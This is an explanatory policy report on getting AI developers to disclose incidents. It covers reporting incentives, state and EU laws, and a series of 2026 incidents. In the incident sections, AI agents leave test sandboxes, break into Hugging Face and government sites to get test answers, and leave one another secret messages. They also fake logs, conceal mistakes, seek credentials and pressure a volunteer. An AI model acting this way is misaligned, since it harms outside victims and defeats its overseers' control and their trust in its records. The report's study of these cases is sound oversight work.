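# Getting rival AI developers to report incidents and capabilities truthfully

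## Why developers have reasons to withhold reports

AI incident reporting means telling a government, other companies or the public that an AI system has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers have worked under similar reporting rules for decades, but the developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are newer to it. Developers test their models before release and keep the logs afterwards, so they often learn of a failure first and know the most about it. They could also lose customers, lawsuits or a competitive lead if the failure becomes public. When a developer reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the developer withheld it. Anyone writing reporting rules therefore has to work out when reporting truthfully is in the developer's own interest.

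### What there is to report, and who receives it

Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something nobody had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose, the event is an incident if the patient takes it and a near miss if a pharmacist spots the error first. Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common standards, counts only events in which harm or a breach of rights took place, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm". A duty to report "incidents" covers far more events under the database's definition.

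We can only guess how many more AI incidents are harmless than harmful, but medicine gives an idea. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which about 82 percent of reported safety events hurt nobody and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI is similar, most of the incidents we could learn from have no victim who might complain.

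Unlike an incident report, a capability report covers what a model can do, even if it has not done it yet, such as how well it finds flaws in software or whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen.

A developer can send any of these to a government, a closed group of other developers, or a public database. Governments can demand reports and act on them, and laws in California and the European Union require developers to report the most serious events. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), propose giving governments the fullest account, including training runs in progress. Rival developers and outside experts would get only the parts on risks, harms and safeguards.

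Governments are not always eager to collect these reports, though. In December 2025, the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, was still calling for a national incident database in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes the delay to politics. Governments can easily collect data on security flaws because companies want it too, whereas data on harms can raise powerful firms' legal costs. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would create a way to report both security flaws and harms at the federal level.

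Developers can also share information only with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, have agreed to do this with some safety information.

The best-known public collection of incident reports is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began in late 2018 and modeled on aviation's accident records. It held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026. Volunteers and editors add the entries, mostly from press coverage. When Agarwal and Nene examined the database in May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of its entries, and British and American news outlets supplied the largest shares of the underlying reports. Submitters received nothing in return. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), who works on the database, warns against treating its clusters of incidents as rates of harm. One recent batch includes many cases from Kosovo because Atherton searched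 for incidents there. The founders hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but McGregor concedes that after eight years this has not happened in the way they had hoped.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested whether companies disclose incidents that are already public. The study matched the database's entries for 2019 to 2026 to companies listed in the United States, which gave 307 incidents at 21 companies, and checked each company's securities filings for the following year. Four incidents were mentioned specifically, and another three appeared through a legal consequence. In 278 cases, the filings discussed AI risks in general terms without naming the event. The few exceptions mostly involved large sums or formal legal action, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise,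 General Motors' robotaxi business. These findings don't show that any company broke the law, since securities rules cover only what a reasonable investor would consider important. The sample also excluded privately held companies. Still, if companies rarely name events the press has already covered, there is little reason to expect more candour about events it has missed.

### What a report costs and what it brings

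McGregor stresses the risk of legal liability. To win damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, a plaintiff has to show a harm, and an honest incident record lists harms and their causes. Plaintiffs can obtain that record through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. The danger became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending. Even McGregor, who founded a public incident database, advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that adds no liability.

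Investigating an incident can also be expensive. OpenAI's review of its agents' unauthorised access to outside systems covered 50 petabytes of data and was costing more than $500,000 a day in October 2026, according to a Guardian report summarised in *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight* (Linford, 2026). *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes the volume of incidents under review at OpenAI and Anthropic.

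A developer can avoid much of this expense by not looking very hard for incidents. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer was slow to discover an incident or slow to disclose it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

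A developer that files a report may lose customers to a competitor that has reported nothing, whatever the reason for its silence. Competitors may also learn something useful from the report, such as how the model works or which line of research has run into trouble. Kolt and colleagues add that developers may refuse to report first without some assurance that their rivals will be exposed in the same way.

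Reporting also has benefits. A government agency may help contain the damage or trace an attacker. Developers may also learn from other companies' reports, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats the common view that shared accident databases deserve much of the credit for the safety of commercial flying. But a developer already knows what its own report contains, so the lessons go to other companies, and it learns from the exchange only if they file too.

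Credibility is a benefit of disclosure that a single company can more easily keep for itself. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that disclosure backed by outside verification lets a careful developer prove that it is careful, and may reduce its legal exposure. This argument depends mostly on verification, because without it a developer that hides its incidents can publish the same report as one that has had none.

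### Rules under which the truth pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for people who hold private information and act in their own interests. A set of rules is incentive-compatible when each party does best by reporting the truth. If parties can decline to take part, the rules must also meet a participation constraint, which requires that nobody be worse off inside the scheme than outside it.

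A reporting scheme can get frank reports from its members but attract few companies, or attract many that don't report frankly. The US Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential system for reporting close calls on the railways, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. The system received no reports from the rest, however frank those 23 may have been. According to Wei and Heim, some of the 23 later withdrew because they thought the system did little good.

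The revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s, narrows the search for good rules. For any set of rules, if every party responds in whatever way suits it best, there is a simpler set that leads to the same outcome. Under the simpler rules, each party states what it privately knows, and telling the truth is its best move. In the proof, the designer promises to act on each party's behalf, exactly as a party with the stated information would have acted under the original rules. A party that lied would get the designer to play a strategy meant for a party with different information. If that strategy had been more profitable, the party would have chosen it under the original rules.

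If no rule based on truthful reports can achieve a goal, no other arrangement can either. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the best achievable outcome is good, and it relies on two assumptions that are hard to justify here.

The designer must be able to commit to the rules, which means keeping to them after reading the reports, but there is no single designer. A state regulator can promise to go easy on a developer that comes forward, but that promise doesn't bind private plaintiffs, other states or the next administration. In April 2024 Kolt and colleagues cited a presidential order that required developers to give the US government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. By June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues described the order as rescinded. A developer that had complied could not take its information back. A regulator may also change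 its own mind, because an alarming report gives it good reason to tighten the rules that led the developer to report.

The designer must also know the possible types, meaning the private situations a party might be in, and what each outcome is worth to each type, though not which type it faces. This is a fair approximation for an auction of a painting, but not for AI. Bommasani and colleagues call the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models largely uncertain, and want reporting criteria broad enough to catch dangers nobody has foreseen. Nobody can list every type when the next failure may be of an unfamiliar kind. The payoffs are just as hard to know, because only the developer has much idea what a few months' lead is worth to it, and its estimate probably changes whenever a rival releases a model. The principle is still useful for showing that a proposal cannot work, but much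 less useful for writing one.

### The reporting condition

A simpler piece of arithmetic goes further. Take a developer that has found an incident which no outsider yet knows about. If it reports, it suffers a loss L_r (legal claims, investigation, departing customers, ground given up to rivals) and gains a benefit b. If it stays quiet, it runs a chance p of being found out. In that case it suffers a loss L_d from the incident and an extra penalty F for having concealed it. Reporting costs the developer no more than hiding when

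L_r − b ≤ p(L_d + F)

The penalty for concealment, F, may have to be large. In an invented example, L_r and L_d are both $20 million, b is $2 million, and p is 0.1, so one hidden incident in ten comes to light. Reporting then costs $18 million net, while hiding without a penalty costs $2 million on average. For hiding to cost at least as much as reporting, 0.1 × ($20 million + F) must reach $18 million, so F must be at least $160 million.

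That is eight times what the incident costs the developer. In general, the penalty has to be at least (L_r − b)/p − L_d. Dividing by p makes it large, because with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, every dollar a developer saves by keeping quiet takes ten dollars of exposure to offset. The $20 million is invented but not outlandish. An investigation would use it up in forty days at the daily rate OpenAI gave for its review.

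The same figures show why voluntary schemes struggle. Suppose a group of developers sets F at $160 million for any member caught concealing. Each member then reports, at a net cost of $18 million per incident. A developer that never joined faces no such penalty and expects to lose only $2 million per incident by hiding it. Membership therefore has to provide other benefits worth at least $16 million per incident, most plausibly the lessons in other members' reports. With this in mind, Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule under which only developers that contribute reports receive them. They also suggest a bond, which a developer would pay on joining and get back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. A bond would give a voluntary group a penalty it could collect, but it would not make joining more attractive.

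A developer loses less by reporting a near miss, L_r, because nobody has damages to claim. But the chance of discovery, p, is also smaller, perhaps by a larger proportion, and the required penalty, F, rises very fast as p nears zero. Raising F therefore looks like the wrong way to get near misses reported. Wei and Heim find agreement in the safety literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, which amounts to reducing L_r instead.

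The condition leaves out several things. It assumes the developer knows about the incident, but a larger F might lead some developers to avoid learning about incidents. It treats a company as a single decision-maker, although the engineer who saw the failure and the lawyer who advises silence face different losses. It allows only for reporting or hiding, while real reports can be late, or accurate but incomplete. L_r also varies, because a developer looks more reckless if it reports alone than if all its rivals report too. The condition is still useful because it separates the terms, so a legislature, a regulator or an industry group can change one and see how much the others still have to change.

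### Which way the errors run

Developers seldom gain by inventing incidents of their own, so errors in incident reporting are mostly omissions. A legal duty to report does not solve this by itself. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines, and expect reporting to work best where the reporter and the authority want the same thing. Collisions between wildlife and airliners in the United States seem to be such a case, since an airline presumably loses very little by reporting one. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 percent of these collisions reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems.

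Developers can have reasons to overstate a model's capabilities to some audiences and understate them to others. Investors and customers pay for capability, which is a reason to exaggerate it. Morrison (2026), summarizing a study of company filings, notes that US securities regulators have brought cases over alleged "AI washing", the overstatement of what a company's AI does. Bommasani and colleagues list scores on tests of finding software vulnerabilities among the ways to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. A developer whose model scores just above such a threshold has a reason to want a lower score, and some control over how hard its testers try. With a rival, a developer could be tempted either way, since a high figure might discourage the rival from trying to catch up and a low one might keep it from hurrying. The same company could rationally give its investors a high figure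 and its regulator a low one at the same time, and enforcement against AI washing would address only the high one.

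## Which events the law requires developers to report

A law that requires incident reports has to define which events developers must report. This definition, called the trigger, usually has several elements, such as a type of harm and a degree of certainty. If any element is missing, the developer can lawfully stay silent. The penalty for concealment, F in the reporting condition, is then zero, and whether the developer reports depends on what else it stands to gain or lose.

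Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to injury, death or more than a billion dollars of damage. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a thief would need them to run the model.

Most of these duties are recent. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union.

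### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 (*California SB 53*, 2025, in the legal archive AGORA) became law in September 2025. New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which its legislature later rewrote to be closer to California's law. Illinois also followed, with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must report any "critical safety incident", which the laws define identically as any of four events:

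- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

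A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

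Only the deception category can cover an event that harmed nobody. For everything else, the duty begins after the damage is done.

The laws differ in how sure a developer must be that an incident occurred before it has to report. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed the same deadline and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, but legislators won a 72-hour deadline and a lower standard of certainty. *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also uses reasonable belief. Because a developer controls its own investigation, it can argue in California that it has discovered nothing until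 the investigation is over. In New York or Illinois, it may have to report before then.

Even the lower standard depends on the developer noticing something. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. If the event had been reportable, the reporting period would have started in September under any of the three laws.

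If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states cut the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority. Otherwise the developer files a brief report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but each state will publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

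Every frontier developer must report, but the fines apply only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller developer could hide a critical safety incident without risking a fine under any of the three reporting provisions. Few frontier developers are likely to be that small, since training on this scale is expensive, but a well-funded start-up might be.

### The European duty

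Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". If a "serious incident" occurs, the company must tell the European Commission's AI Office about it, and about possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission says in its reporting template that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

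The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is lower than the American one, because property damage can be serious at well under a billion dollars. But one of these outcomes must actually occur, so developers don't have to report near misses. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* describes this as odd in a law built around risk, because the drafters defined a serious incident as a risk that has already materialised.

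The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, supplies the deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's own list of outcomes doesn't include cybersecurity breaches. The Commission's guidelines, like the Code, treat them as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that this guidance isn't binding.

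The reporting duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents from a provider, and an incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes.

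| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 | AI Act, Article 55 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
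| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Officials must protect confidential information |

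### Federal demands without a federal law

In the United States, the federal government has asked developers for more than the states have, but with less legal force. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Fischer and Presta describe the accord as a commitment to several layers of controls and audits.

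The demand for incident reports came the following month, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill out a practice form, and when that form failed to load, the model found the real one. According to Hoefer, a White House task force responded that developers must report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. Within days, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting to federal officials.

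The next day, three federal agencies published practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. The three were CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity, the signals intelligence agency NSA, and NIST, which sets technical standards. The central term in these practices is the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the visa applications seem to fit. An attack in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving does not count. The agencies also define a control near miss, an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and offer channels for reporting both.

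The agencies' definition covers much of what the state laws omit, but developers can ignore it because the practices are voluntary. The Accord is voluntary too. The task force used the word "must", but at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

Some general laws may cover AI incidents even though they weren't written for them. Merken and Scarcella (2026) note in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But a model could behave alarmingly in testing without affecting investors or personal data, so these laws may not require the developer to report it.

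Federal standards could still become binding through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois will accept only a federal regime that also requires independent audits.

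### The Hugging Face breach

Events in July 2026 tested the wording of these laws. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

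OpenAI supplied the missing name five days later. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the company called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". It had been testing internally how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Without being told to, they left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

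More details came out in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, which rules out every category of critical safety incident except deception. The models had evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. That conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, but the fit has no legal effect without the required harm.

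Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), writing for the legal think tank LawAI, worked through the elements of the deception category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They could not tell whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The models had bypassed restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public showed that they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs, which became public a month later, make deception much easier to argue.

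The law also excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside the exception. If the exception covered anything that happens during any test, developers would not have to report most of what they discover before release.

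The remaining element, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with little financial damage a long way from mass casualties. One could reply that hundreds of agents had just attacked another company together and tampered with the record of the attack, which seems like evidence about what a worse attack would look like. SB 53 doesn't settle the matter because it provides no baseline for measuring the increase. A developer may also need a full investigation to judge how much risk an incident reveals. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law requires developers to have this knowledge before they must report, even though reports are meant to produce it.

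California interpreted the law narrowly. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Snow's reading is defensible, though others are possible, and other developers now know how the state is likely to treat a similar event. By contrast, the OECD's public incident monitor, whose entries are partly AI-generated, lists the breach as an incident in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

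OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, although it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the breach led to any of the outcomes in the Act. Küsters also notes, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Office nevertheless judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI later filed another report, about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* said such filings were "not just a tick-box".

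OpenAI's openness about the attack on Hugging Face doesn't prove that voluntary disclosure works. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the chance that someone would trace it to OpenAI was much higher than for an incident with no outside victim. A high p can make reporting worthwhile even when F is zero.

### How wide the trigger should be

Arnold and Llerena argue that if developers must report only mass harm, governments will learn little that they would not learn anyway. This seems right, because an event that kills fifty people would probably be discovered without a report, and a legal duty adds most where no outsider has seen anything. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report theft of model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology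 and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases and, alongside the wider reporting duty, testing a safe harbor for developers that report early and candidly.

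The state laws already apply to models used only internally, because their definition of a critical safety incident has no exemption for unreleased models. Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Hugging Face breach fell outside the injury and damage categories because it did too little harm, and it would have done so even if the models had been on sale. Adding the words "internal use" to the state laws would therefore change little unless the harm thresholds were also lowered. Adding them to the EU rules could matter more, because they would answer the objection based on Article 2(8).

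The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, argues against broad reporting triggers in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the breach. It says that too many reports could make the important ones harder to notice, that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things, and that short deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, and it worries that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. Its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have an interest in opposing a wider duty because they would have to comply with it, but their arguments may still be right.

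The worry about noise is reasonable, because OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of security incidents in 2026, and a small state office could not usefully read a separate 72-hour report on each. But near misses don't need to be reported as quickly as disasters. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports, which companies could anonymise and aggregate, with rapid notice only for the most severe events. The office could manage a quarterly table of near misses from each of a handful of developers.

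The Forum's argument about vagueness applies as much to the present laws as to a broader one. "Materially increased catastrophic risk" is narrow, but two careful lawyers could not say whether it covered the best-known AI incident of the year. The federal definition of a control incident is much broader and probably easier to apply, since an engineer can often tell from the logs whether an agent did something nobody told it to do. But it includes the vague word "significant", which a regulator would need to clarify with examples.

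The claim about voluntary sharing is harder to assess. Under the state laws, the duty to report an incident depends on whether the developer knows about it, not on whether it has told anyone else. Telling competitors creates no new duty, but it means more people could notice a failure to report. The companies with most reason to stop sharing would therefore be those that planned to break the law. A badly drafted rule could do more damage, for example by requiring a company to report whatever it hears from a competitor, but legislators could exempt such information. The Forum calls the first year of its sharing agreement promising but gives no figures. Its pilot runs among member companies, so governments learn nothing from it directly.

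The objection to short deadlines applies only weakly to the state laws, because the first report need only be a few lines and the developer can amend it later. Waiting for certainty can also delay reports too long. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, OpenAI took a month to tell the government. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

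A wider trigger would not by itself make developers report near misses, because the reporting condition would still have to hold. It could also lead developers to record less. Arnold and Llerena see this danger in any duty that depends on a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for one, because a company can then reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach, according to Mission Local. It may have less to lose than its rivals because it has already made its worst incident public. Asked about the law's limits, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom said SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require officials to reconsider what counts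 as a critical safety incident, and only the legislature can change that definition.

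## How unreported incidents come to light

A penalty for concealment deters only a developer that might be caught. In the reporting condition, p is the probability of being caught. An unreported incident comes to light only if it leaves a trace that outsiders can see, someone recognises the trace as the work of an AI system, and someone connects that system to a company. If each step succeeds half the time, p is one in eight.

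### How the incidents of 2026 became public

Many of the incidents that became public in the summer and autumn of 2026 were months old by then.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | When it became public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems | January 2026 | August | 9 September | Anthropic |
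| Agents take unauthorised actions during British government tests | 25–28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | The government's testers |
| OpenAI agents gather on a German wiki | 24 May–22 June | By early September | Early September | Reuters |
| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI models | From October 2025 | In the six months before disclosure | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents probe an Australian health statistics site | 20–21 June | By 23 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister and outside researchers, on the same day |
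| Agents probe a US Education Department site | 17 June | By 25 September | 25–26 September | OpenAI and outside researchers, within about a day |
| A Claude model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 9 October | Anthropic |

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It began the review two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the breach, and found three incidents within a day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

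Outsiders had caught part of one of these events. A model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and PyPI's automatic defences removed it, but only after fifteen systems had run it. Apparently nobody traced the package to Anthropic until the company came forward. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter similarly discarded the false police tip as spam before it reached detectives. Such filters limit the harm, but they also make people less likely to ask where the material came from.

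Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach but had not yet begun its investigation at Anthropic. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. An outside investigation can evidently make discovery more likely even before it begins, because the company has to assemble its records first.

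In the same assessment, Anthropic corrected its earlier account. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements because it wanted to disclose quickly. A prompt, sincere report can therefore still be wrong, in this case in a way that made the company's models look better than they were.

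The British case differs because the developers never controlled the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so it was also disclosing a weakness in its own practice.

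Other developers also found incidents once they had reason to look. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that similar cases quickly turned up at other firms after the Hugging Face breach. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three, according to The Indian Express.

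OpenAI had less control over the timing of its disclosures. In early September, Reuters documented thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board. Volunteers began searching for more, and according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), they kept finding new sites. Fortune (2026) reported activity before and after the period the original investigators had described. OpenAI eventually confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

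On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in which models concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not supposed to have, or put files on the public internet. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says OpenAI observed all six "in the last six months". If both are right, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the earliest incident.

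On 23 September, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government sites. Within three days, OpenAI said that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) named the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive on an "extensive and ongoing review" of how its agents had used the internet. The Axios report on the tens of thousands of episodes under investigation at the leading companies followed on 26 September. Many of these episodes may turn out to be trivial, but only the companies can know.

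Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) disclosed four kinds of less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request.

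Developers were the first to disclose several of these incidents, which seems to count against the worry that they hide whatever they can. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after finding them, even though the victims it reached had not known about them. But every large developer was under suspicion at the time, and once Anthropic had notified the victims and its testing partner, it could no longer count on the incidents staying secret. The record also can't show how many incidents developers found and did not disclose.

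### Traces on public websites

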